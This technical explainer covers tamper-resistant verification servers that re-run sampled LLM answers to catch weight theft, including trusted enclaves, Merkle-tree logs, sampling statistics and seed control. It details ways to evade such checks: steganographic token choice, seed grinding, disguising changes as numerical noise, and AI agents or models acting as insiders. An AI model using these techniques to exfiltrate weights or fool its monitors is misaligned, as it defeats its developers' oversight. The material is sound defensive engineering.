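# Building verification servers an attacker cannot tamper with: trusted hardware, auditable code and independent verifiers

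## What a verification server does and why it must be trusted

A verification server, or verifier, is a computer that checks the work of another computer running an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It takes a record of a prompt and the model's answer, repeats all or part of the computation, and reports whether the answer is consistent with the result. This check is useful to AI companies because their inference servers, the machines that run a model for its users, are complicated, change often and accept outside traffic. An intruder who takes over an inference server can alter the model's answers or use them to smuggle out data. The verifier checks the answers on a separate machine, which ideally the intruder does not control.

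*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind for large language models. The design guards against weight exfiltration, which is the theft of a model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) by sending them out of the data centre. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for its training and without the owner's safeguards.

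A company can throttle most of the routes by which data leaves a data centre. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among the security measures in its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 Standard, one of its tiers of protection. Answers to users are harder to restrict, because the inference server has to send them. Rinberg and colleagues therefore suppose that an attacker fully controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside who poses as a customer. The attacker hides pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers, a technique known as steganography. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at many positions more than one token would read naturally. If "big" and "large" would both fit, the attacker can send "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and the accomplice can recover that bit from an answer that looks normal.

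In an example using figures from Rinberg and colleagues, a provider has a model of 1 terabyte (TB) and sends out about 1 TB of answers a day. They assume an average answer of 2 kilobytes, or roughly 500 million answers daily. An attacker who could fill all of these answers with stolen data would extract the whole model in a day. This is the worst case, because readable text can hold far less hidden data. With a verifier in place, the attacker can still smuggle data out, but must either risk discovery or slow down, perhaps until the stolen model is out of date. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their checks would stretch the one-day theft to more than 200 days.

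### Logging, re-running and escalation

The API server, a gateway between the inference server and the outside world, logs every prompt and answer. With each pair it stores the seed and references to the exact model release and code version. A language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then draws one token using pseudorandom numbers, which are all determined by a starting number, the seed. Given the same model, prompt and seed, an honest server should draw the same token every time, which leaves an attacker very little freedom to choose tokens. In practice, small rounding differences between runs, called numerical noise, occasionally change a token even without tampering.

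The verification server picks a random subset of the logged answers and re-runs them with a copy of the model and code that the company trusts. In this re-run, called a prefill, the server passes the recorded prompt and answer through the model in a single pass and computes the token probabilities at each position, given the recorded text before it. It does not generate a fresh answer to compare with the recorded one, because a single differing token near the start would change the text that follows and make every later comparison worthless. The server then uses the recorded seed to work out which token should have been chosen at each position and compares it with the token that was sent. It treats a token as suspicious if an honest run would almost never have produced it.

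The company's security team then reviews large discrepancies and starts a deeper audit when they exceed a statistical threshold. Rinberg and colleagues outline a series of escalating responses. The team can limit how much text a suspect account or machine may send, quarantine and examine the machine, or talk to the customer, whose odd traffic may have an innocent explanation. If flags from separate systems agree, the team opens a full incident. A stricter variant holds back answers until they pass verification and regenerates those that fail, but users must then wait for the verifier.

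The design does not specify how to add up suspicion across tokens, customers and machines, because the defender cannot know in advance how an attacker will spread the theft. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, give one rule for combining the evidence over time. They also assume that the attacker cannot alter the verifier.

### Why a slow, isolated machine is enough

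Engineers tune the inference server for speed because customers wait for its responses, but no customer waits for the verification server. If a verdict arrives an hour late, the security team learns of a problem an hour later, which matters little when a theft takes weeks. The operator can therefore trade speed for security by using simpler code, fewer connections, and hardware chosen for protection rather than throughput. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server could even be largely air-gapped, meaning that it connects to the network only at limited times and over a secure channel.

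The verifier also needs to check only a random sample of answers. If a share *p* of all answers contains stolen data and the verifier draws *n* answers at random, the chance that it misses every tampered one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 percent, this chance falls below 1 percent at about 460 draws. A security team may want more than one tampered answer before it acts. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that collecting 100 of them with the same 99 percent confidence takes 12,460 draws. For the provider with 500 million answers a day, 460 draws are about one answer in a million, and 12,460 are about one in 40,000.

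An attacker can respond by tampering with fewer answers, but the theft then takes longer. At 1 percent of traffic, the tampered answers hold at most 10 gigabytes a day, so stealing the 1 TB model takes at least 100 days. At 0.01 percent, the verifier needs about 46,000 draws to be equally sure of hitting one tampered answer, but the theft takes more than 27 years. These figures overstate the verifier's chances because they count every tampered answer drawn as caught, whereas a careful attacker will try to make the changes look like numerical noise. They also assume that the attacker cannot predict which answers will be drawn.

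The prefill re-run itself is also more efficient than generation. To generate text, a model must compute each token before it can begin the next, and for every token it reloads a large store of intermediate results from memory, which leaves much of the processor's arithmetic capacity idle. In prefill, the text already exists, so the model can process all positions in parallel. Rinberg and colleagues put prefill throughput at typically 3 to 10 times that of generation, and at 3 to 5 times for short prompts and answers. The gap widens as texts get longer.

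### The assumption underneath

Verification doesn't help if the attacker can change the checking program. A verifier that passes everything is worse than none, because the security team stops looking. Rinberg and colleagues' first trust assumption is therefore that the verification server executes its code correctly. Their other assumptions concern the logs, the random draw, the seeds and the verifier's own outgoing traffic. They call protecting the verifier one of the core challenges of the proposal, since an adversary who could corrupt the inference servers may well try the same methods on the verifier.

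They name three properties that might support the assumption. The first is trusted compute. The verifier could run on processors with built-in protection against their own operator, either graphics processors (GPUs) or, less efficiently, ordinary CPUs. The second is simple code, which is possible because the verifier doesn't need to be fast, and which lets the company closely monitor every change. The third is independence. An attacker would have to break into the verifier as well as the inference server, and the company could run several verifiers in mutually isolated environments, each with its own team of engineers or AI agents.

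These proposals take up a few lines of an appendix. Rinberg and colleagues did not build a verifier with any of the three properties or test one against an intruder. Their experiments instead measure how much information an attacker could still hide in tokens that the check accepts, and the results hold only if the verifier is sound. For a company that finds a protected second system too expensive, they mention the fallback of using a version of the code from before the break-in as the reference. That works only if the company knows when the break-in happened.

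Security engineers call a component "trusted" if others rely on it, so that its failure would break the guarantee, and "trustworthy" if it deserves that reliance. The verifier in this design is trusted because the verdict depends on it. Hardware protection, simple code and independent teams might also make it trustworthy, but each can be weaker than it looks.

### The vocabulary of trusted hardware

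A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's operator. If an administrator at a cloud company copies the memory of a verifier running in an enclave, the copy is unreadable ciphertext. Older enclaves held a single process, but newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, hold a whole virtual machine and are called confidential virtual machines.

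An outsider cannot tell from the shield alone which program is running behind it. The platform therefore computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the enclave. A hash is a short string that changes when its input changes. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering a line of a measured program, and the measurement failed to match in all ten trials.

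In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of the measurement and sends it to someone elsewhere. An auditor in another country, for instance, can compile a verifier's published code, compute the expected hash and compare it with the one in the signed statement. The auditor then acts as the attestation checker, the party that decides whether to accept an attestation. Much of the specialist literature, including *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (2022), calls this role the "verifier", which can be confused with the verification server.

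A signature can be trusted only if its signing key is secure. The root of trust is the key, chip or organisation on which the rest of the chain depends, such as Intel for Intel TDX or Amazon for the Nitro Enclaves in its cloud. If the root's signing key leaked, an attacker who obtained it could issue valid-looking attestations for enclaves that do not exist.

The trusted computing base is wider and includes all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the verdict to be right. If a fault in a mathematics library can change the verdict from "tampered" to "honest", the library belongs to the trusted computing base. The processor and its firmware belong to it too. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explicitly includes the software that checks the attestation. The inference server should stay outside it. The same paper warns that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity".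 An enclave will run a careless or malicious checking program and sign an attestation for it, just as it would for a good one.

### Other checks with the same need

A verification server that its host cannot tamper with is useful for more than preventing weight theft. A regulator may want to know how a model performs on a safety benchmark when the developer will not share the weights and the auditor will not share the questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the benchmark inside an enclave, so that the developer and auditor can keep these secret from each other.

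Content filters raise a similar problem. The developer of an online AI agent may claim that a filter, or guardrail, screens every response, but customers cannot check this. Jin and colleagues run the filter in an enclave and attach an attestation to the response as proof that the filter ran. They stress that this does not prove the response is safe. One of the filters they tested, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study the published filter to find ways around it.

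*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design for parties that do not trust each other at all. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its design is also based on random sampling from records that the operator committed to beforehand. It adds air gaps and repeats the computation on several trusted computing bases of different makes, so that a flaw in one of them does not necessarily determine the result.

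### Evidence of deployment

At least one large laboratory, Anthropic, has built a prototype for live traffic, according to an update on its security goals. The prototype checks whether a particular set of weights produced the answers. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic so that it could detect changes made in transit between systems. It has already found one fault this way, which it describes as extremely rare and benign. Anthropic now uses the term "inference verification" instead of "provable inference" because, it says, there are several ways to reach high assurance in the token stream.

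This is the company's own account of a prototype. It is good evidence that a provider can check live traffic against known weights, but much weaker evidence on the harder problem of protecting the verifier from tampering, because a check that works on production traffic can still be subverted by an intruder who reaches the checking machine. Rinberg and colleagues also thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from "implementing the proposed scheme in real-world settings", but they don't name an operator or describe the system. No known public account describes a laboratory that runs a verifier with protected hardware, simple code and independent teams, or one that has let skilled attackers try to subvert its verifier.

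## Naming the attackers and protecting what the verifier reads and sends

A team that builds a verifier should begin by listing who might attack it and what each attacker can reach. Protected hardware, simple code and independent operation stop different attackers, so a team without the list may choose the wrong protection. The table covers five attackers.

| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | What helps | What does not help |
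|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder who controls the inference server | Every answer before it leaves, and the network nearby | Independence; simple code, which has fewer flaws to exploit | Protected hardware, unless the intruder also reaches the verifier's host |
| Malicious administrator or cloud operator | The verifier's operating system, storage, network and power | Protected hardware; a second verifier under another operator | Simple code alone, because the administrator can replace it |
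| Person with physical access | Chips, memory, cables and drives | Verifiers in separate buildings with separate guards | Simple code; enclaves help only in part |
| Person who can alter code before deployment | The checking program, its libraries and the tools that build it | Simple code that others review; a second verifier with separately written code | Protected hardware, which runs the altered program faithfully |
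| AI agent with access to company systems | Whatever its accounts allow, often several of the above | All three, if people review the code and the agent has no account on the verifier | Independence on paper, where the same agent maintains every verifier |

Rinberg and colleagues mainly consider the remote intruder, whose outside accomplice can choose the prompts, the sampling settings and the rate of requests. The verifier's independence is the main protection here, because controlling the inference server doesn't give the intruder a password for a machine that other people run. But the verifier still has to read records containing text that the intruder wrote. If the program that reads them has a flaw, the intruder could use a malformed record to take over the verifier. A short program is likely to have fewer such flaws.

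An administrator already has the passwords, so on an ordinary machine they can swap the checking program for one that passes everything. An enclave prevents this if someone checks its attestation, since the new program would have a different measurement. The administrator can still switch the enclave off, feed it old records or block its reports, so the security team has to treat a missing verdict as an alarm.

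Someone with physical access to the machine can do more, including attacking the enclave hardware. They might also leave with a drive that holds the weights, and checking answers would not prevent that. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access. So do Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, where the attacker must send the weights over the network. Stopping physical attacks requires measures such as guards and locked cages.

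Controls on people and process matter most against someone who changes the code before anyone installs it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists change management and two-party authorization among its security measures. If a company required two-party authorization for changes to the verifier's code, a dishonest engineer would need an accomplice or a careless reviewer to tamper with it.

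An AI agent may combine several of these positions. A coding agent that can edit the verifier's source is an insider, and if it also manages cloud accounts, it is an administrator. Giving each verifier its own team of agents helps little if the agents are identical, because they may all make the same mistake. Rinberg and colleagues' scheme does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. The re-run uses the same weights and seed, so it would reproduce the hidden message and detect no discrepancy.

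The list should also state how capable each attacker is. Anthropic aims its ASL-3 protections at sophisticated non-state attackers. Rinberg and colleagues use a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. They want to help companies move from level 3, which stops criminal syndicates and insiders, to level 4, which stops most standard operations by leading state agencies.

### Why a sound verifier can still be wrong

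Even if the verifier runs exactly the right program on hardware that nobody can tamper with, the intruder can still deceive it by sending a customer an answer full of stolen data and writing the honest answer in the log. The verifier then re-runs the honest answer, finds a perfect match and reports no problem.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes the same point about a system that re-runs parts of a model's training or inference inside an enclave. In its approach, the computation can be checked only if the stored records are intact, and one procedure combines both checks. The four remaining assumptions of Rinberg and colleagues cover what the verifier reads and sends. The logs must be complete and unaltered, the attacker must not know which answers the verifier will sample, the attacker must not choose the random numbers, and the weights must not leak through the verifier.

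### Keeping the log complete

An inference server that keeps its own log can leave an answer out or record a different one. The logging device therefore has to sit on the path that answers take out of the building, and log the same bytes it sends. Rinberg and colleagues use the API server for this. They also recommend a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which no message may leave unless it matches an incoming request.

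An attacker might also leave the real log intact and connect the service to a dummy one. The design in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) guards against this with proxies, which are programs that relay traffic. The proxies compare a hash of their configuration over an attested connection to confirm that they are using the expected log, and forward application traffic only if the check succeeds.

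If the company might cheat, an outside auditor cannot rely on the company's gateway. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps hash all traffic and send only the hashes to the auditor, who can later demand the data behind any of them. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, let the company confirm that the auditor receives nothing else. The design still needs a hardware test, and it works only if physical inspection rules out any hidden cable or radio link.

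An attacker can leak information by faking hardware failures that cut answers short. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the choice of where to cut an answer could encode about 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs has roughly 96 failures a day, which gives about 1 kilobit a day. That is far too little to send a model's weights, but enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in about five hours. The log should therefore record interrupted answers as well as complete ones.

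### Detecting later changes with a Merkle tree

Someone may try to edit a correct log. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing the records in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of records into one short hash called the root. Changing any record changes the root, because the logger computes it from all of them. The logger hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until one hash remains.

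This example tree has four records, with the hashes 12, 45, 78 and 36. Real systems use a strong hash function such as SHA-256, but the example uses a toy rule that anyone can check by hand: multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits.

```
              root 55
            /         \
         51             86
        /  \           /  \
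      12    45       78    36
      R1    R2       R3    R4
```

The left pair gives 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so its parent is 51. The right pair gives 486, so its parent is 86. The two parents give 3 × 51 + 7 × 86 = 755, and the root is 55.

To check that record 3 is the one the logger originally stored, the verifier needs the record, the trusted root and two other hashes: 36, from record 4, and 51, from the left half of the tree.

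1. The verifier hashes record 3 and gets 78.
2. It combines 78 with 36 and gets 86.
3. It combines 51 with 86 and gets 55, which matches the trusted root.

If an intruder had altered record 3 so that its hash became 21, the second step would give 15 and the third would give 58, so the verifier would reject the record. This example has only a hundred possible hashes, so a forger could soon find a false record that fits. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same hash.

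This check, called an inclusion proof, stays small as the log grows. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) gives its maximum length in hashes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of records, rounded up. For a day's log of 500 million answers, a proof would need at most 29 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

An intruder who controls the whole log could still change a record and compute a new root to match. Rinberg and colleagues therefore propose that the logging device sign the hashes with a private key that exists nowhere else. They also want every system that refers to a log entry to keep its own copy of the hash and check periodically that the entry is still there. The intruder would then have to break into many systems at once. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, uses a similar arrangement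 for website certificates. Outside parties check a log's operation, add their own signatures and may keep full copies.

Those parties also need to know that a new root continues the old log. *PDFS* (2018) describes a tree design that produces a short consistency proof, which shows that the newer log only adds to the older one. But an intruder on the logging device can rewrite the latest records until a root covering them has left the device. At 500 million answers a day, about 350,000 accumulate every minute, so the device should publish its roots often.

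Rinberg and colleagues propose a second tree for model checkpoints, the saved versions of the weights. Without it, an intruder might replace the verifier's reference model and make dishonest answers look correct. In their design, the inference server checks records and models against the two trees when it loads them. A compromised inference server can skip that check, so the verifier has to repeat it.

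### Drawing records that nobody can predict

An attacker who knows which answers the verifier will draw can hide data in the others. Knowing that the verifier skips long answers or works only at night would be enough. An attacker who can influence the draw can make tampered answers less likely to be drawn.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest drawing the sample inside an enclave, which they consider "almost certainly sufficient". The logger should publish the root for a batch before anyone samples from that batch, so that nobody can repair a record after learning that the verifier will check it. The verifier should also fetch records from the log without going through the inference server, because the requests would reveal the sample to that server.

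Two parties who distrust each other can generate random numbers together without sharing an enclave. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol to do this for network messages, and the same protocol could select records. Each side picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash of the number with random padding. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as one side is honest. A party that dislikes the result might refuse to reveal its number, so the rules must count a refusal as a failed check.

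### How many records to check

The chance that *n* random draws miss every tampered record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the tampered share. Setting it to 0.01, for 99 percent confidence, gives

*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 1 percent, this is 4.605 / 0.01005, or 459 draws after rounding up. For small *p*, the formula is close to 4.6 / *p*, so if an attacker tampers with a tenth as many answers, the verifier needs about ten times as many draws.

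Rinberg and colleagues calculate that collecting 100 tampered answers takes 12,460 draws. That many draws would contain about 125 tampered answers on average, and the extra 25 allow for an unlucky sample.

The formula does not include total traffic, so a provider with 50 million answers a day and one with 500 million both need 459 random draws to catch tampering in 1 percent of answers. Cankaya and colleagues make the same observation and calculate that 3,200 checks would reveal false reporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent confidence.

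Checking a fixed share of traffic can therefore be misleading. Checking one answer in a million means 500 checks a day at the larger provider, with a better than 99 percent chance of hitting a tampered answer, but only 50 at the smaller provider, with a chance of about 39 percent.

At 1,500 draws a day, the verifier needs about a month to make the 46,000 draws required to detect tampering with 0.01 percent of answers. If the provider sends out 1 TB of answers a day, at most about 3 GB of stolen data will have left by then.

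If the check flags only one tampered answer in ten, the verifier needs about 4,600 draws instead of 459 to flag one at *p* = 1 percent. Honest answers also cause false alarms. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues on four models, 41 to 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one token that did not match the re-run, so a security team cannot treat one mismatched token as proof of theft.

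### When the theft is over before the verdict

Rinberg and colleagues compare random checks to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They add that this works only if the prisoners cannot all escape at once. Random checks deter an attacker who must tamper with answers day after day. If the attacker can take everything at once, the verifier only provides evidence afterwards.

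In one of their examples, 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, each server has to send 100 megabytes, which takes less than a second over an unrestricted 1-gigabit connection, too little time for anyone to respond.

The remedy is a hard limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that an attacker cannot steal more than 10 GB from a data centre that lets out only 10 GB, whatever the method. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own bandwidth controls as preliminary and said it expected eventually to set limits low enough to make it very difficult to steal a model before detection. A company should set the limit low enough that sending a whole model takes longer than drawing a sample, checking it and shutting down the leak.

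The company should base this calculation on the compressed size of the model. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to about a sixteenth of its size. After further training to repair the damage, the compressed model lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A thief can take the time for that repair, whereas a company that serves users needs a model it can run at once. If the same ratio held for a 1 TB model, the thief would need to send only 62.5 GB, and the 200 days that Rinberg and colleagues calculate for the theft would shrink to less than two weeks. Brown and colleagues think larger models may compress even further, but their evidence comes mostly from measuring errors in the reconstructed weights.

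They also give a formula for the thief's chances. If the defender has a fixed probability *q* of noticing the theft each day, a theft that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)^*T*. With a 1 percent daily chance of discovery, a 160-day theft succeeds about 20 percent of the time. Compression by a factor of 16 shortens the theft to 10 days, which succeeds about 90 percent of the time.

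A very large cluster faces a similar problem even with a working verifier. Cankaya and colleagues infer from Rinberg and colleagues' results that an attacker can still hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the attacker could send out about 40 megabits of hidden data a second, enough to steal 1 TB in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer. Still, a company cannot apply a safe period based on one provider's figures to a much larger system.

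### Random numbers the attacker cannot choose

An attacker who chooses the seeds can smuggle out data without altering any generated tokens. Suppose the attacker and the accomplice agree on a way to turn any answer into a number from 0 to 255. The attacker tries one seed after another until the answer's number matches the next byte of stolen data, which takes about 256 tries on average. An honest server would produce the same answer from the recorded seed, so the re-run matches.

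This method is slow and wastes computing power, but it suits small secrets such as an encryption key. A 256-bit key would fit in 32 answers, and Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to open it.

To prevent this, a trusted generator must produce the seed, tie it to one request, and limit and record retries. Rinberg and colleagues also advise companies not to let users set seeds. Their general threat model allows an outside attacker to set them, which conflicts with their later assumption that no attacker can influence the seed. A builder should follow the stricter rule and not let users set seeds.

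The system must then expand the seed into the many random numbers that an answer requires. Rinberg and colleagues propose computing H(*K*, *σ*), where *σ* is the seed, *K* is a secret key and H is a secure hash function such as SHA-3. Without the key, an attacker cannot work out in advance which seeds would give useful answers. The seed must also be long enough that nobody can try every possible seed.

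The key protects little if the inference server holds it, because the intruder controls that server. In a stricter version, a separate trusted system keeps the key and computes H(*K*, *σ*, *x*), where *x* is the prompt and all the tokens so far. The inference server must commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next one. This stops an intruder from searching through many possible continuations for one that carries the message. The two systems must communicate for every token, but Rinberg and colleagues expect the cryptography itself to add little overhead compared with running the model.

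Experiments by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues show how much an attacker gains from knowing the seed. Their method caught attackers who did not know the seed in every simulated stream of traffic, typically after 6 to 14 responses. Attackers who knew the seed could restrict their changes to places where rounding errors might have caused the same mismatch. On one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method caught none of these attackers within 250 responses.

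### Letting out only the verdict

The verifier needs a copy of the weights to re-run the model, which gives attackers a second place to steal them from. But the verifier doesn't have to answer customers, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest blocking everything it sends except its decision.

The effect depends on what the company counts as a decision. Suppose the verifier checks 12,460 answers a day and sends one bit for each, 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail. An intruder who controlled every bit could send about 1.6 kilobytes a day and would need more than a million years to steal a 1 TB model. Now suppose an engineer turns on a debugging option that reports the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, answers of 500 tokens and 4 bytes for each probability, the reports come to more than 3.7 TB a day. The intruder could hide the whole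 model in them within seven hours.

Investigators will sometimes need more than a pass-or-fail verdict. They can examine the details on a machine inside the protected area and take out only their conclusions. The verifier should send its verdicts in batches of fixed size at fixed times, because an intruder could otherwise encode data in the delays between verdicts.

The verifier's report needs protection on its way to the security team. An administrator who cannot forge a "pass" report might save yesterday's and send it again today. The verifier can prevent this by signing each report together with a serial number and the root of the log it checked. The security team then rejects any report with an old number or the wrong root.

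## Choosing the hardware: CPU enclaves, GPU enclaves or plain isolated machines

A verification server has to run on a machine that its attackers cannot control. Builders can run the verifier in a CPU enclave, extend that enclave to a GPU, or use an ordinary computer that a separate team keeps in a locked room. An enclave protects the verifier even from the machine's operator, but the locked room requires trusting everyone who has a key. The choice depends on who the attacker is, how large the model is and who has to believe the verdict.

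### CPU enclaves

On an ordinary server, the operating system can read and change the memory of every program, so an administrator could find the word "fail" in the verifier's memory and overwrite it with "pass". On a cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, has the same access.

A confidential virtual machine removes this power by encrypting its memory. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the process:

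1. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary memory key.
2. An encryption engine inside the processor encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.
3. Host software that reads the memory gets ciphertext, because the key never leaves the processor.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that with Intel TDX, the hardware also detects tampering, such as the host restoring an old copy of the data. The administrator can then no longer change "fail" to "pass" unnoticed, unless the enclave itself has a flaw.

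The host can still stop the verifier, deny it processor time or hold back its verdicts, and enclave makers do not promise to prevent such attacks. The security team therefore has to time the verdicts by its own clock.

Data also needs protection when it leaves the enclave's memory. Disks and network cards cannot read that memory, so software in the confidential virtual machine encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area, where the device can read it. TDX does not encrypt the disk automatically, so a builder who forgets to set up disk encryption may leave the verifier's records, or even the weights, readable to the host.

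Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 2 models under both technologies. For SGX they used Gramine, a small software layer that stands in for an operating system. The builder lists the program to run, the files it may trust and where to get its decryption keys. When the program requests something from outside, such as a file, Gramine intercepts the request and checks or encrypts the data that passes through.

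SGX has a smaller trusted computing base than a confidential virtual machine because it leaves out the full operating system. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which proposes enclaves for confidential safety audits, lists the trusted software in a confidential virtual machine as the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the program that starts other programs, the software that runs containers and the application itself. A fault in any of these could change a verdict.

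A verifier with a short checking program seems well suited to SGX. But re-running a language model requires large numerical libraries, which make many requests to the operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found that Gramine handled some of these requests slowly, and that TDX was much easier to use for complex work. A confidential virtual machine is therefore the practical choice for most verifiers, if the builder removes every service the check does not need. AMD's SEV-SNP uses similar mechanisms to TDX.

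A CPU enclave can hold a fairly large model. Chrapek and colleagues ran models of up to 70 billion parameters entirely on CPUs. The largest was too slow for comfortable chat, but a verifier doesn't need to respond at conversational speed. But a CPU may round differently from the GPU that generated the original answer, which adds numerical noise.

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have a different root of trust. A customer's ordinary virtual machine launches the enclave and exchanges data with it through a single local channel, and Amazon's hypervisor keeps the two apart. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, warns that a flaw in the hypervisor could break that separation or let an attacker forge attestations. The customer has to trust Amazon regardless of which component holds the memory keys, because Amazon supplies both the hardware and the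 hypervisor. Amazon says it designed the system to give its staff no access, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim. A Nitro Enclave is therefore a good defence against the customer's own administrators, but a customer who suspects Amazon needs a different system.

### Why a GPU needs a CPU enclave

Large models run on GPUs, which lie outside the CPU's protected memory. A GPU has its own memory and connects to the CPU over a link called PCIe, where an attacker who controls the host can read or change the traffic. Nvidia first offered protection against this in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100. They encrypt traffic to and from the CPU and block the host from most of the GPU's memory.

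This protection works only with a confidential virtual machine, because a GPU carries out work that a program on the CPU prepares. The program loads the weights, sends the commands and reads the results, while driver software configures the GPU and negotiates its encryption keys. An intruder inside the confidential virtual machine could send the GPU the wrong calculation or change the results after they come back. Encrypting the link would not prevent this, because the encryption protects whatever data is sent, including false data.

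Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a leaner arrangement in which the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) holds the only decryption key. Software on the CPU forwards ciphertext it cannot read, so the CPU needs no enclave. They also describe using an accelerator that has no protection of its own, with the CPU or hypervisor giving the enclave exclusive access to it. Data still crosses the link between the enclave and the accelerator unencrypted, and they call this approach "not airtight".

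### Following one batch through the GPU

Gu and colleagues' study of Nvidia's H100 and Asad and Grunseid's tests of the newer B200 show the route the data would take if the verifier re-ran a batch of logged answers on these GPUs.

1. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for each kind of traffic. The H100 has eight copy engines, which move data in and out. Each has different keys for the two directions and for ordinary programs and the system kernel, which makes 32 keys. The confidential virtual machine also checks the GPU's attestation before it sends any work.
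2. The verifier prepares the batch in private memory. Nvidia's software encrypts it with the key for traffic to the GPU and writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer, an area of memory that both the host and the GPU can read.
3. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. A counter advances with every transfer, so an attacker cannot pass off an old batch as a new one.
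4. The GPU runs the model on the decrypted data. A firewall prevents the host from reading the protected region.
5. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Hopper sends these results unencrypted, and its successor, Blackwell, encrypts them.
6. A copy engine encrypts the token probabilities with the key for the opposite direction and places them in the staging buffer. The confidential virtual machine checks and decrypts them, and the verifier compares them with the log.

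Gu and colleagues had to infer part of this route because CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on a GPU, is closed-source. Asad and Grunseid later supplied direct evidence for the route data takes out of the GPU. While copying 8.25 GiB from a B200 GPU, they counted 17,505 calls to the decryption software, which handled a total of 8.44 GiB.

Gu and colleagues also tested the firewall by trying to read every control register that an H100 exposes over PCIe. These registers hold the GPU's settings. The share of reads that returned a value fell from 7.94 percent with the protection off to 0.02 percent with it on. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and Nvidia does not publicly document what they do.

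Some coordination data also stays unencrypted in the staging buffer. The host can see where the queue of control commands begins and ends, and can change these positions to repeat, reorder or skip commands. Gu and colleagues did not use this to produce a false result, but they consider it a partial loss of integrity. This should worry anyone building a verifier more than a leak would, because a skipped command might leave part of a check undone.

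### What changes from Hopper to Blackwell

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their memory. The memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and tap its wiring to read them, which would probably destroy it. Nvidia's threat model excludes such attacks. The links between GPUs are easier to reach. Early software avoided this problem by allowing only one protected GPU in each confidential virtual machine. A later mode allows several, but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone who can tap these links could read or alter the intermediate results that the GPUs exchange.

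This makes Hopper less suitable for running the verifier of a very large model. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB of memory each, so a 1 TB model needs at least 13, which must all exchange data. A B200 has about 183 GB of usable memory, so six would hold the weights.

Asad and Grunseid confirmed on a server with eight B200 GPUs that Blackwell can run models across GPUs with NVLink encryption on. The protection disables one feature, multicast, which sends the same data to several GPUs at once. Software that depends on multicast has to combine results another way, which may change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. A builder should check how much numerical noise this adds.

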